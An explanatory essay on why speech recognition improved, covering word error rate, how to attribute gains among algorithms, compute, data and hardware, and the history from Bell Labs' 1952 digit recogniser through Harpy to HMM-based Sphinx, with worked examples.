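# Why speech recognition improved: algorithms, computing power, data and microphones

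## How speech recognition is measured, and what it means to say what caused a gain

In speech recognition, a machine converts spoken words into written text. A system that Bell Labs built in 1952 could recognize ten digits spoken by one person, while current systems transcribe open conversation in dozens of languages. Scharenborg (2007) wrote in *Reaching over the gap* that researchers generally acknowledged that recent gains came largely from more computing power and more recorded speech to train on. Other versions of this common explanation add better microphones, and most give little credit to new algorithms. Whether the explanation is right depends partly on what counts as improvement and partly on how to divide credit among causes that work together.

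### What a recogniser does

A recording is a long list of air-pressure readings, and two people saying the same word produce very different lists, so the first step is to summarise the recording. Kaldi's *Feature extraction*, a page from the manual of an open-source speech toolkit, describes the usual method. The program cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds. For each frame, it runs a Fourier transform, which splits a wave into its component frequencies, and then adds up the energy in a set of frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which is finer at low pitches, as human hearing is. The result is a short-time spectrum, which shows roughly which frequencies were loud at that moment.

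Nothing in these spectra marks where one word stops and the next starts. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a review from the mid-1990s, illustrates this with the phrase "grey whales". The signal has no gap between the two words, and the vowel they share looks different in each because the neighbouring sounds blend into it. A machine therefore has to identify the words and their boundaries together, rather than cut the audio into words first and look them up afterwards.

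The classic design does this with three parts. The acoustic model scores how well a candidate string of sounds matches the frames. The language model scores how likely a sequence of words is, whatever the audio: "grey whales" and "grey Wales" sound the same to many speakers, and only the language model has a reason to prefer the first. The search looks for the word sequence $W$ with the best combined score given the frames $X$:

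$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_{W} \; P(X \mid W)\, P(W)$$

Here $P(X \mid W)$ comes from the acoustic model and $P(W)$ from the language model. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a ten-word sentence has $10^{30}$ candidates, so the search has to discard nearly all of them without scoring them. A better search algorithm and a faster computer both help in the same way, which is one reason it is hard to divide credit between them.

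Many newer recognisers are end-to-end models, single networks trained to map audio directly to text. They merge some of the parts that older systems kept separate, though most still start from spectra and many still search among candidate transcripts.

### Word error rate

The standard score is the word error rate, or WER. A person transcribes the test recording. A program then lines up the machine's transcript with the person's, using as few edits as possible, and counts three kinds of error: substituted words ($S$), deleted words ($D$) and inserted words ($I$). With $N$ words in the human transcript,

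$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says "call the clinic and ask for doctor Moran on Tuesday", which is ten words. One machine returns "call a clinic and ask for the doctor Moran Tuesday". It replaced "the" with "a", inserted "the" before "doctor" and dropped "on", so $S = 1$, $D = 1$, $I = 1$ and the WER is 3/10, or 30%. Another machine returns "call the clinic and ask for doctor Warren on Thursday", which has two substitutions and a WER of 20%. The second machine gets the better score even though it got both the doctor and the day wrong.

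Error rates can be much higher in real conversation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example from a recorded family telephone call, in which a recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion over thirteen spoken words, for a WER of 76.9%. WER can even exceed 100%, because insertions add to the number of errors but not to the number of spoken words it is divided by, so it is not quite the percentage of words a machine gets wrong, although people often read it that way. If someone says "stop" and the machine writes "is top", it has made one substitution and one insertion against a single spoken word, for a WER of 200%.

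Researchers report changes in WER in percentage points or as relative reductions. A fall from 20% to 15% is 5 points, or a relative reduction of 25%, because a quarter of the errors are gone. A fall from 4% to 3% is the same relative reduction but only one point. Large gains reported in speech recognition are usually relative reductions.

Two pieces of housekeeping matter more than they look. Before scoring, programs normalise both transcripts: they strip out "um" and "uh", treat "I'm" and "I am" as the same, and unify spellings and numbers. A laboratory that normalises more generously will report a lower WER from the same output. Then there is chance. Errors come in clumps, since one misheard word often spoils the next, so a test that treats each word as an independent trial will be too confident. The standard remedy, which Jurafsky and Martin set out, cuts the test into segments separated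 by words that both systems got right. For each segment it takes the difference in error counts, $Z_i$, and then it computes

$$W = \frac{\bar{Z}}{\sigma_Z / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{Z}$ is the average difference, $\sigma_Z$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of segments. With more than about 50 segments, a $W$ beyond roughly 2 in either direction is unlikely to be luck. Many published gains are a few tenths of a point, and for gains of that size this check decides whether there is anything to explain.

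The more serious complaint, which the clinic example illustrates, is that a wrong "the" counts as much as a wrong name. To measure how much this hides, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *KeyASRBench*, marked names, products and technical terms in ten hours of Chinese and English speech, mostly podcasts and discussions. They then counted how often seven recognisers lost a whole phrase or produced it too many times. Conventional error ranged from 5.31% to 12.91%, while error on the marked phrases ranged from 13.61% to 33.81%. In one sentence, a system transcribed the product name "Claude Code" as "Cloud Code", which added 1.69 percentage points to the WER.

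The two measures also ranked the systems differently. On the English clips, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lower WER by 0.32 points, but StepAudio 3 ASR Max did better on the marked phrases by 7.36 points. This comparison needs some caution because Wei and Zhao filled most of their test with clips that at least one of three chosen systems had transcribed badly, and those three included Qwen3-ASR-1.7B but not StepAudio. Phrase error was still 10.65% to 27.31% on a half-hour control set chosen without looking at any system's output, so the selection does not fully explain the hidden errors.

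Researchers have proposed many alternatives to WER. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) lists scores that give names more weight, scores that compare meanings numerically, and scores that have a language model grade how serious each error is. Jurafsky and Martin observe that researchers mostly agree that some errors should count more than others but have not found a weighting scheme that suits every use. WER therefore remains in use, and because it is almost the only measure that results from the 1980s and the 2020s share, any history of the field has to rely on it. Such a history will understate how much users benefited from advances that mainly corrected rare names, and overstate the benefit of those that mainly corrected small words.

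### Three kinds of progress

People mean different things when they say that speech recognition "improved". The clearest meaning is fewer errors on the same recordings, scored the same way.

Another kind of progress is reaching the same accuracy faster or at lower cost. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public comparison that covered 86 systems in March 2026, measures speed separately from accuracy by timing the open models on one type of graphics processor. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC 1.1B with an average WER of 7.40% and OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 with 7.44%, a negligible difference in practice. Parakeet transcribes 2,730 seconds of audio per second of computing and Whisper 146, so an hour of speech takes Parakeet about 1.3 seconds and Whisper about 25. Whisper's extra time is not all wasted, since it handles 99 languages and Parakeet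 only English. Accuracy and speed can also improve together. The mid-1990s review reported that over about a decade WER had fallen by more than a factor of five while speed had risen by several orders of magnitude, and it credited the speed jointly to better search algorithms and faster computers.

Progress can also mean success on a harder task. Difficulty depends on the size of the vocabulary, the microphone, the noise, the speaker's accent, and whom the speaker is addressing, since people talk more slowly and clearly to machines than to each other. The error rates Jurafsky and Martin collect from around 2023 and 2024 vary widely between tasks.

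| Task | WER |
|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, read audiobooks, easier part | 1.4% |
| Switchboard, telephone calls between strangers | 5.8% |
| CALLHOME, telephone calls between family | 11% |
| CHiME-6, dinner parties with distant microphones | 25.5% |

Scores on different speech recognition tests aren't directly comparable. The Bell Labs machine of 1952 got 97% to 99% of its digits right, which is better than the Switchboard figure, but recognizing digits is much easier than transcribing conversation. People often overlook such differences when they join results from different tests into one line on a chart, or conclude that progress has stalled when researchers have only moved on to harder recordings.

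### The four inputs

The candidate causes fall into four groups. Algorithms cover how a system represents sound, what kind of model it uses, how that model is trained, and how the system searches possible transcriptions. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training or running a system. Data is the speech and text that a system learns from. Recording hardware covers microphones, alone or in arrays, and the channel that carries the sound to the computer, such as a telephone line.

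These four causes overlap. More data usually means more training compute, because there is more to process. A program that adds artificial noise to clean recordings is an algorithm that produces data. An array of eight microphones is hardware, but it is of little use without an algorithm to combine the eight signals. Separating the causes is still useful because they depend on different decisions. A laboratory can buy computers or pay transcribers, but spending more does not guarantee a better algorithm.

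### Splitting the credit

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers train an old method and a new one, each once on a small collection of speech and once on a large one. They then test the four resulting systems on the same recordings.

| | Little data | Much data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40% | 30% |
| New method | 38% | 15% |

The new method and the extra data together bring WER from 40% down to 15%, a gain of 25 points. Whether the method appears to be a minor contributor or the main cause depends on which came first, even though the four systems are the same either way. If the method came first, it accounts for 2 points (40 to 38) and the data for the other 23 (38 to 15). If the data came first, it accounts for 10 points (40 to 30) and the method for 15 (30 to 15).

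The Shapley decomposition, from game theory, deals with this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. The method gets (2 + 15)/2 = 8.5 points and the data (23 + 10)/2 = 16.5, which add up to the full 25. Alone, the method is worth 2 points and the data 10. The other 13 points appear only when both are present, and are split equally between them. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used the technique to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data.

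Giving half to each is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show what would have happened without one of the inputs, which is often what people want to know when they ask for a cause. Error would have been 30% without the new method and 38% without the data, and these figures don't depend on the average. The average also varies a little with the scale used. The method's share is 34% when counted in percentage points and 38% when counted in relative reductions (that is, in logarithms of the error rates).

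The number of systems needed also grows quickly. Two inputs at two levels need four systems. Four inputs need sixteen, and each input's contribution has to be averaged over the 24 orders in which the inputs could be changed. Experimenters seldom test more than a few of the combinations. Erdil and Besiroglu used predictions from a fitted formula, so the share of the gain they assign to each input depends on how accurate the formula is.

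Another approach is to estimate how many times more training speech the old method would need to match the new one, rather than assign percentages of credit. This data-equivalent gain is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the target error rate. The old method can reach an easy target with modestly more data but may never reach a hard one, in which case the gain is infinite. A claim that a method was "worth ten times the data" therefore means little without an error rate. Erdil and Besiroglu found the same problem when measuring gains in terms of compute. They estimated that algorithmic progress in image recognition halved the compute needed for 60% accuracy about every 7.7 months, and the compute needed for 88% accuracy about every 0.7 months.

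### Evidence that can settle it

Researchers can separate the causes of a gain by training the old method on the new data, or the new method on the old data. A chart of error rates by year isn't enough, because methods improved, computers became more powerful and collections of speech grew over the same decades.

Other fields have done this well. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how Thorsten Koch and colleagues ran old optimisation software on new computers and new software on old computers. Over two decades, the hardware had become about 20 times faster, and the algorithms had improved by a factor of about nine on one class of problem and about 50 on another. Erdil and Besiroglu also describe how the researcher Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, which cut its error rate by more than half with no more data or compute. Yet when he tried a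 miniature version of a much newer design, the vision transformer, with the same small amount of data and compute, it did badly. This is a real example of the 38% cell in the invented table, because a method that looks nearly useless at a small scale can still be what makes more data and compute worth using.

Reruns can be biased for or against the old method. Old methods run today benefit from decades of improvement in the underlying software, which makes them look better than they were. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded reimplementations from their data partly for this reason. But the people doing the rerun have often built the new method, and may tune the old one less carefully than its inventors did.

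Both kinds of experiment need a fixed test set, which can become less reliable over time. A system trained on material from the web may have already been trained on the test recordings, and Srivastav and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out. They score each system on several collections, so that a suspiciously good result on one of them stands out. A fixed test does rule out clearer test recordings as the cause of a gain. Researchers recorded the Switchboard conversations over telephone lines in the early 1990s, and newer microphones cannot improve those recordings. When error on them falls, the cause has to lie in the training data, the compute or the algorithms.

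## 1952 to 1976: hand-written knowledge against simple search

K. H. Davis, R. Biddulph and S. Balashek built the 1952 Bell Labs digit recogniser from analogue circuits. The throat and mouth resonate at frequencies called formants, and each vowel has its own formant pattern. The machine estimated the formants during the vowel of each digit and used them to tell the digits apart (Furui, 2005, *50 Years of Progress in Speech and Speaker Recognition Research*). Formants vary from person to person, and the machine worked for only one speaker.

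Other machines of the 1950s were about as limited. In 1959 Fry and Denes, two researchers at University College in England, tried to recognize four vowels and nine consonants. They improved accuracy by adding statistics on which sounds may follow which in English. Theirs was the first recognizer with something like a language model. Computers were still too slow for this work in the 1960s, so several Japanese laboratories built special-purpose hardware to recognize vowels, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) or digits.

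### Stretching one word to fit another

Two approaches competed in these years, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*. One compared each new word with recorded examples, called templates. The other used layers of linguistic rules to guess what the speaker had said, and chose the highest-ranked guess.

Template matching is difficult because people say the same word at different speeds. Speeding up or slowing down the whole recording doesn't correct for this, since a speaker may stretch the vowel but not the consonants. Dynamic time warping corrects for it by matching each frame of the template to one or more frames of the new word, while keeping the frames in order.

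Suppose that a single number describes each frame (real systems compare whole spectra). The template for a word is 1, 5, 2, and someone now says the word more slowly, giving 1, 1, 4, 5, 2. The program draws a grid with the template down the side and the new word along the top. In each cell it writes the lowest total mismatch of any alignment that reaches that cell:

$$D(i,j) = |t_i - x_j| + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

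Here $t_i$ is the template's frame $i$ and $x_j$ is the new word's frame $j$. The first cell has no predecessor, so it holds only its own mismatch. Every other cell holds its own mismatch plus the smallest total among its neighbours above, to the left, and diagonally up and left.

| | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | **0** | **0** | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| **5** | 4 | 4 | **1** | **1** | 4 |
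| **2** | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | **1** |

The bottom right cell gives a total mismatch of 1, and the bold cells show the alignment that produces it. The template's 1 aligns with the first two frames, its 5 with the 4 and the 5, and its 2 with the last frame. A different word's template (4, 1, 2) has a total mismatch of 8 against the same input, so the program picks the first word.

This example has 41 possible alignments, and the program finds the best one by filling in 15 cells. For two half-second words of 50 frames each, there are more than $10^{36}$ possible alignments, but the program fills in only 2,500 cells. No plausible improvement in computers could have made it practical to check every alignment instead.

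Furui credits the idea to Vintsyuk in the Soviet Union and, independently, to Sakoe and Chiba at the Japanese company NEC. Few people outside the Soviet Union knew of Vintsyuk's work until the 1980s. With this technique and better measures of how far apart two frames are, isolated-word recognition became usable in the 1970s. But template matching was poorly suited to continuous speech with a large vocabulary. A basic system needs a separate grid for every word it can recognize, and it needs the start and end points of each spoken word.

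### Pierce's letter

In 1969 John R. Pierce, a senior research manager at Bell Labs, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the main American acoustics journal. According to Furui (2015), a retrospective with the same title, Pierce argued that people hear only a small part of what others say and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, for example, native English speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreign speaker cannot. Pierce concluded that a general recogniser would need roughly the intelligence and linguistic knowledge of a native speaker, that nobody would build one soon, and that special-purpose machines could do very little. He also accused the field of wasting money on deceptive work that had produced no solid knowledge.

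Bell Labs stopped its research on speech recognition and resumed it a few years later, when Fumitada Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. American funding continued despite the letter. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was already sponsoring work at Stanford, including Vicens's doctoral thesis, *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer* (1969). ARPA soon paid for a much larger effort.

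### The ARPA programme

A study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell drew up the plan in 1971. The group agreed with Pierce about what was missing. Huang, Baker and Reddy recall in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014) that it wanted systems to use many more sources of knowledge, at six levels (acoustic, parametric, phonemic, lexical, sentence and semantic). Many people expected that using the higher levels would require breakthroughs in artificial intelligence.

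The group avoided Pierce's objection by choosing a narrow task. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) lists the targets for 1976. A system had to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room with a good microphone, and could adjust slightly to each speaker. The vocabulary was 1,000 words, and the grammar could be highly artificial. The system had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and take only a few times as long as the speech itself on a computer performing 100 million instructions per second. That came to about 300 million instructions per second of speech (300 MIPSS).

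This "semantic error" is less strict than WER, because a sentence counted as correct if the machine did what it would have done with a perfect transcript. At the end of 1976, Hearsay-II had a semantic error of 9% but got at least one word wrong in 19% of sentences.

Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, was the system closest to the study group's ideas. It consisted of separate programs called knowledge sources. For example, one proposed syllables, another proposed words, and another checked whether a string of words was grammatical. They communicated only through a shared database, the "blackboard", where each could post a guess or build on another's. A scheduler ran whichever program seemed most likely to make progress.

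The acoustic guesses were poor, so the order in which the system pursued them mattered a great deal. The program that proposed words from the sound alone found only about 75% of the words actually spoken, and on average it ranked a correct word about 4.5th among some 20 wrong ones. In one experiment, Erman and colleagues compared the scheduler with a version that had the same knowledge but ran the programs in no particular order. Better search alone cut sentence error from 48% to 29% and computing time by more than half.

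HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean", came from the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman and answered questions about travel planning. Its overall design resembled Hearsay-II's, but its programs called one another directly. One of its search methods guaranteed that the first complete sentence it found would be the best-scoring one it could find, though this can require a lot of extra searching.

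### Harpy

Harpy also came from Carnegie Mellon, and it grew out of a comparison between two earlier systems there. Hearsay-I, from 1972, used separate knowledge modules. Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974, put all its knowledge into one network and searched every path through it. It was an early use of the hidden Markov model. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives average sentence error rates of 69% for Hearsay-I and 51% for Dragon, but Dragon was 5 to 10 times slower. In *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Lowerre (1976) examined which design choices accounted for the differences. Harpy kept Dragon's single network but dropped its transition probabilities and exhaustive search.

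To build the network, a compiler first turned the grammar into a graph of words, in which every route from start to finish was a permitted sentence. It then replaced each word with a small graph of its possible pronunciations and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. For 1,011 words, the resulting network had 15,000 nodes, each standing for a short sound. Compilation took 13 hours on a PDP-10, a large research computer of the time, but did not have to be repeated for each sentence.

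To recognize a sentence, Harpy divided the recording into short segments and looked for the route whose sounds fitted them best. If $m(n, x_t)$ is the mismatch between node $n$ and segment $x_t$, the best score for reaching that node is

$$S_t(n) = m(n, x_t) + \min_{p \to n} S_{t-1}(p)$$

where $p$ runs over the nodes that lead to $n$. This is almost the same calculation as in the alignment grid, with a branching network in place of a single template. Harpy's addition was a rule for giving up on paths. After each segment, it kept a node only if

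$$S_t(n) \le \min_k S_t(k) + B$$

where $B$ is the width of the beam. Suppose the best path so far begins "please help" and has a mismatch of 12, while "please show" has 15 and "please sell" has 31. With a beam of 10, Harpy drops "please sell" and keeps the other two, so "show" can still win if the next sounds fit it better. When many paths score about equally well, the beam keeps more of them and the search slows down. When one is clearly ahead, few survive and the search speeds up.

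Beam search can miss the correct path if that path looks bad early on and falls outside the beam. But it greatly reduces the computation needed. Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of its 15,000 nodes, or roughly 450.

### What Harpy's win shows

Dennis Klatt reviewed the programme's results in 1977. The figures below come from a later comparison by Wayne Lea, which Erman and colleagues reproduce. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows at each point, so a higher number means a harder task.

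| System | Words | Branching factor | Test sentences | Semantic error | Computing cost (MIPSS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 1,011 | 33 | 184 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 1,011 | 33 and 46 | 22 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 1,097 | 196 | 124 | 56% | 500 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the targets, and it used less than a tenth of the computing they allowed. HWIM's result is weak evidence about its design, because the system had to handle a far less restrictive grammar and was not tuned to individual speakers.

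The comparison with Hearsay-II is much better. The two systems had the same task, the same grammar definitions and the same programs for cutting the sound into labelled segments, and Erman and colleagues consider their results directly comparable. The accuracy figures in the table are still weak evidence. Hearsay-II's 9% error rate means two wrong sentences out of 22, and a system with a true error rate of 5% would get at least two wrong about 30% of the time. Reddy reports a higher error rate for Hearsay-II, 16% on about 100 sentences with Harpy's grammar, so a real difference in accuracy is more likely. Harpy was undoubtedly faster, although the ratio varied, with Reddy putting Hearsay-II at 2 to 20 times slower.

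It is harder to say how much of the difference was due to beam search. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, suggest that Harpy was more accurate for three reasons. Its search was efficient enough to keep doubtful paths for longer, it had better rules for the sounds between words, and its developers had tested and tuned it far more. Harpy had the better rules by historical accident, and Hearsay-II could have used them too. The extra tuning was partly due to Harpy's efficiency, because faster test runs let its developers do more of them. Beam search therefore helped directly and also made the rest of the system easier to improve.

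People wrote Harpy's grammar, pronunciations and word-boundary rules by hand, just as they did for its rivals, so its success does not show that simple search beat linguistic knowledge. Harpy differed by combining that knowledge in advance, which let a simple program compare whole sentences instead of having separate modules evaluate competing interpretations of fragments.

More training data can't explain the gain, because these systems used so little of it. Harpy had about 20 training sentences per speaker. Better microphones can't explain it either, although the recording channel did affect accuracy. Reddy reports that in a separate test on spoken digits, with 20 speakers and no tuning to individuals, switching to telephone input raised Harpy's error from 7% to as much as 11%.

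### How much computing it took

The remaining possible explanation is computing power, and Harpy did depend on it. If matching nodes made up most of the work, searching the whole network as Dragon did would have needed around 900 MIPSS, three times the programme's limit. Beam search reduced the work enough for a 1976 computer to handle, but a much smaller computer would still have struggled. According to Reddy's summary of its performance, Harpy used 256,000 36-bit words of memory, a little over a megabyte, and cost $5 per sentence. According to Huang, Baker and Reddy, the fastest computer available for routine speech research in 1976 was a PDP-10 with 4 megabytes of memory.

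Histories of the period often say that decoding 30 seconds of speech could take up to 100 minutes, or 200 times real time. The figure seems to come from an April 1980 newspaper story and may describe a system outside the ARPA programme. That system could have been IBM's, because Michalopoulos (1980), in *New Applications & Recent Research*, reported that IBM researchers had reached 91% accuracy on sentences read from a 1,000-word vocabulary. Times of that order are believable for the ARPA systems too. On a computer running one million instructions per second, 30 seconds of speech would have taken Harpy 14 minutes, Hearsay-II about 43 minutes and HWIM more than four hours.

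Some of Harpy's hardware requirements could be relaxed. Reddy's group built a version called Locust, which kept the network in slower secondary storage and fetched pieces as needed. On a PDP-11 minicomputer, Locust matched the speed and accuracy of Harpy on an older model of PDP-10. Another researcher in the group ran Harpy on several processors at once and completed some tasks faster than real time.

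Harpy's network and the time needed to compile it grew quickly as the grammar became more complex, and Reddy thought that the system would not extend easily beyond 10,000 words. Erman and colleagues noted that falling prices for memory and processing would make bigger networks practical. But someone would still have to write the grammar, and Harpy could recognize only sentences that its grammar allowed.

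## 1976 to 1995: statistical models, shared recordings and faster workstations

The systems that replaced Harpy kept its network and beam search, but they learned from recordings much of what Harpy's builders had written by hand. Their main tool was the hidden Markov model (HMM). The mathematics of HMMs had been published by the time Harpy met the ARPA targets in 1976, but HMMs did not overtake other methods until about ten years later. In those years computers became faster, researchers collected more speech, and more laboratories learned to use HMMs.

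### Choosing words by probability

A recogniser should return the word sequence $W$ that is most probable given the recording $X$. Nobody can estimate that probability directly by counting, because no two recordings are identical. Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem, rewrites it in terms of quantities that people can estimate:

$$P(W \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(X)}$$

$P(X)$ is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. That leaves the acoustic model multiplied by the language model. A laboratory can train the two separately, and the language model needs only text, which is much cheaper than transcribed speech.

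The hidden Markov model (HMM) supplies the acoustic part. It describes a sound as a chain of states. In each frame, the model is in one state and produces a spectrum, with probabilities that depend on that state. It then stays in that state or moves on to another. The states are called hidden because only the spectra can be observed in the recording.

Suppose a model of the word "see" has two states, one for the hiss and one for the vowel. To keep the arithmetic short, we label each frame H if most of its energy is at high frequencies and L if most is at low ones.

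| | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 (the "s") | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| State 2 (the "ee") | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The model starts in state 1. After each frame it stays or moves on, with probability 0.5 each, and moving on from state 2 ends the word. A recording of three frames reads H, H, L. Two routes through the model could have produced it:

- States 1, 1, 2: $(0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8) \times 0.5^3 = 0.081$
- States 1, 2, 2: $(0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.8) \times 0.5^3 = 0.018$

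The probability of the recording given "see" is the total, 0.099. The rival word "fee" has the same vowel, but its first sound hisses less, so its state 1 has probabilities of 0.6 for H and 0.4 for L. The same calculation gives 0.048, so the recording is about twice as probable given "see". But if the previous words were "pay the", a language model might give "fee" a probability of 0.02 and "see" 0.0001. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.00096 for "fee" and 0.0000099 for "see", so the recogniser writes "fee".

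Adding up every route is impractical when the machine is also searching through thousands of words. The Viterbi algorithm keeps only the best route into each state:

$$V_t(j) = b_j(x_t)\,\max_i \; V_{t-1}(i)\,a_{ij}$$

Here $b_j(x_t)$ is the probability that state $j$ produces frame $x_t$, and $a_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the formula becomes Harpy's with a transition score added. The work grows in proportion to the number of states and the number of frames, even though the number of routes grows exponentially. The algorithm can occasionally choose the wrong words because it scores the best route (0.081 for "see") rather than the total for all routes. *Training and search methods for speech recognition*, by the IBM researcher Frederick Jelinek, therefore claims only that the algorithm is highly likely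 to find the most probable utterance.

### Learning the probabilities

Labelling every frame with its state by hand is slow, and the boundary between two sounds is often unclear. Expectation-maximisation estimates the model's probabilities without these labels. It starts from rough probabilities and uses them to calculate how likely each frame is to belong to each state. It then re-estimates the probabilities by counting fractions of frames. If a frame has a 70% chance of belonging to a state, it counts as 0.7 of a frame for that state.

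In the "see" example, the first route accounts for 0.081/0.099, or 82%, of the total probability, so the second frame counts as 0.82 of a frame for state 1 and 0.18 for state 2. State 1 then has 1.82 frames, all of them H, so its probability for H rises to 1. State 2 has 0.18 of an H and one L, so its probability for L rises from 0.8 to 0.85. Updating the transitions in the same way raises the probability of the whole recording from 0.099 to 0.187. Further rounds can never lower this probability, but they may settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

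Because the example has so little training data, state 1 now has a probability of zero for L, and the model would rule out any "s" that contained even one L frame. The remedies are more recordings and smoothing, which moves a little probability to events missing from the training data.

For speech, this procedure needs recordings, their transcripts and a pronouncing dictionary, but nobody has to mark where each word or sound begins. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, by John Makhoul and Richard Schwartz, describes this as one of the most important properties of the approach, because training took a lot of computing but little human labour. Much of the algorithm's value came from letting laboratories use recordings and computer time in place of experts, which is a good reason to be wary of ranking the importance of algorithms against that of data and computers.

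Real models had about three states for each sound, and far more than two labels. A typical system kept a codebook of 256 standard spectra and replaced each frame with the nearest one, which discards detail. Later systems scored the frame itself with a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell curves:

$$b_j(x) = \sum_m c_{jm}\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_{jm}, \Sigma_{jm})$$

Each curve has a centre $\mu$, a spread $\Sigma$ and a weight $c$, and one state can combine several curves to cover several typical ways of saying the same sound. According to Makhoul and Schwartz, better probability estimates and smoothing cut errors by about 20% relative to the basic codebook method.

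### Counting words instead of writing grammars

Unlike Harpy's grammar, an n-gram model allows any sentence but gives some a much higher probability than others. A trigram model estimates the chance of a word from the two before it, by counting how often the three occur in sequence in a large body of text and dividing by the count for the first two. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has a trillion possible triplets, and most never appear in the text. For those, the program uses the counts for pairs or single words instead.

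Many linguists and artificial intelligence researchers doubted that such a simple model could work. Linguists knew that no grammar of this kind could describe a natural language. Huang, Baker and Reddy answer that the model was an approximation, not a theory of what language is. If some fact about the earlier words matters, the designer can represent it with its own state.

Perplexity measures how much a language model narrows the choice:

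$$Q = P(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_M)^{-1/M}$$

If 60 words are equally likely at every point, the perplexity is 60. Makhoul and Schwartz give a rule of thumb that error grows with the square root of perplexity. Results from Sphinx, a recogniser that Kai-Fu Lee and others built at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s, fit it well. *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and Reddy, 1990) reports word accuracies of 71%, 94% and 96% at perplexities of 997, 60 and 20, which correspond to errors of 29%, 6% and 4%. Starting from the 29% error, the rule predicts 7.1% and 4.1% for the other two. Headline error rates from the period can therefore mislead, because a tight enough grammar could cut the same acoustic model's error rate to about a seventh.

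### Ideas that waited

Leonard Baum and his colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, developed the theory of HMMs in the late 1960s. Andrew Viterbi published his search algorithm in 1967. In the 1970s three groups applied the theory to speech: Baum's institute, James Baker at Carnegie Mellon with the Dragon system, and Jelinek's group at IBM.

Jelinek (2009) recalled a worry inside IBM that computers would one day be powerful enough for every need, and that the company's business would then dry up. Somebody suggested working on speech recognition because it would use a great many computing cycles. A task force looked into it in 1971, and the group started work early in 1972.

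Only a handful of organisations used HMMs before 1980, when researchers from the Institute for Defense Analyses explained them at a workshop. AT&T and Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), which had built HWIM, then began using them. ARPA started a new programme on continuous speech in 1984. By 1986, twelve years after Baker's first demonstration and almost twenty after the theory appeared, HMMs were beating other approaches. They were the preferred technology by the early 1990s, according to ETHW's *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model*, an engineering history site's account of the work at Bell Labs.

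No experiment tested what caused the delay. Slow computers probably contributed, since Dragon had been several times slower than its rival Hearsay-I. Unfamiliarity with the method probably did too, since laboratories adopted it quickly after the workshop. Faster computers may have made HMMs practical, but they don't explain why HMMs beat templates and hand-written rules, because researchers using those methods had access to faster computers too.

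### Sphinx, step by step

ARPA's programme produced a large shared set of recordings with fixed tests, which the field had lacked. Texas Instruments recorded the Resource Management collection in very quiet rooms, where people read aloud questions about naval ships, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Laboratories in the programme tested their systems on it every six to nine months, explained their methods to one another, and copied whatever had worked.

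*Recent Progress in the SPHINX Speech Recognition System* (Lee, Hon and Hwang, 1989) is the best record of what the methods contributed. It reports tests of successive versions of Sphinx on the same 150 sentences from 15 speakers, none of whom had supplied training speech. The word error rates below are converted from the paper's word accuracies. The word-pair grammar lists which words may follow each word and has a perplexity of 60.

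| Version of Sphinx | WER, no grammar | WER, word-pair grammar |
|---|---|---|
| One codebook | 74.2% | 41.9% |
| Three codebooks | 54.7% | 15.6% |
| + word durations | 50.4% | 16.2% |
| + function-word models | 43.0% | 12.1% |
| + function-phrase models | 40.8% | 11.6% |
| + generalized triphones | 27.2% | 5.8% |
| + triphones across word boundaries | 22.1% | 4.5% |
| + corrective training | 18.1% | 3.8% |

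The two extra codebooks made the largest difference with the grammar. One recorded how the spectrum was changing over 40 milliseconds, and the other loudness and its changes. The system could compute all of this from the frames it already had, but an HMM treats each frame as independent of its neighbours once the state is known, so it largely misses movement unless the frame itself contains a measure of it. Makhoul and Schwartz, citing work by Furui in 1986, also report that adding these rates of change cut errors by about half.

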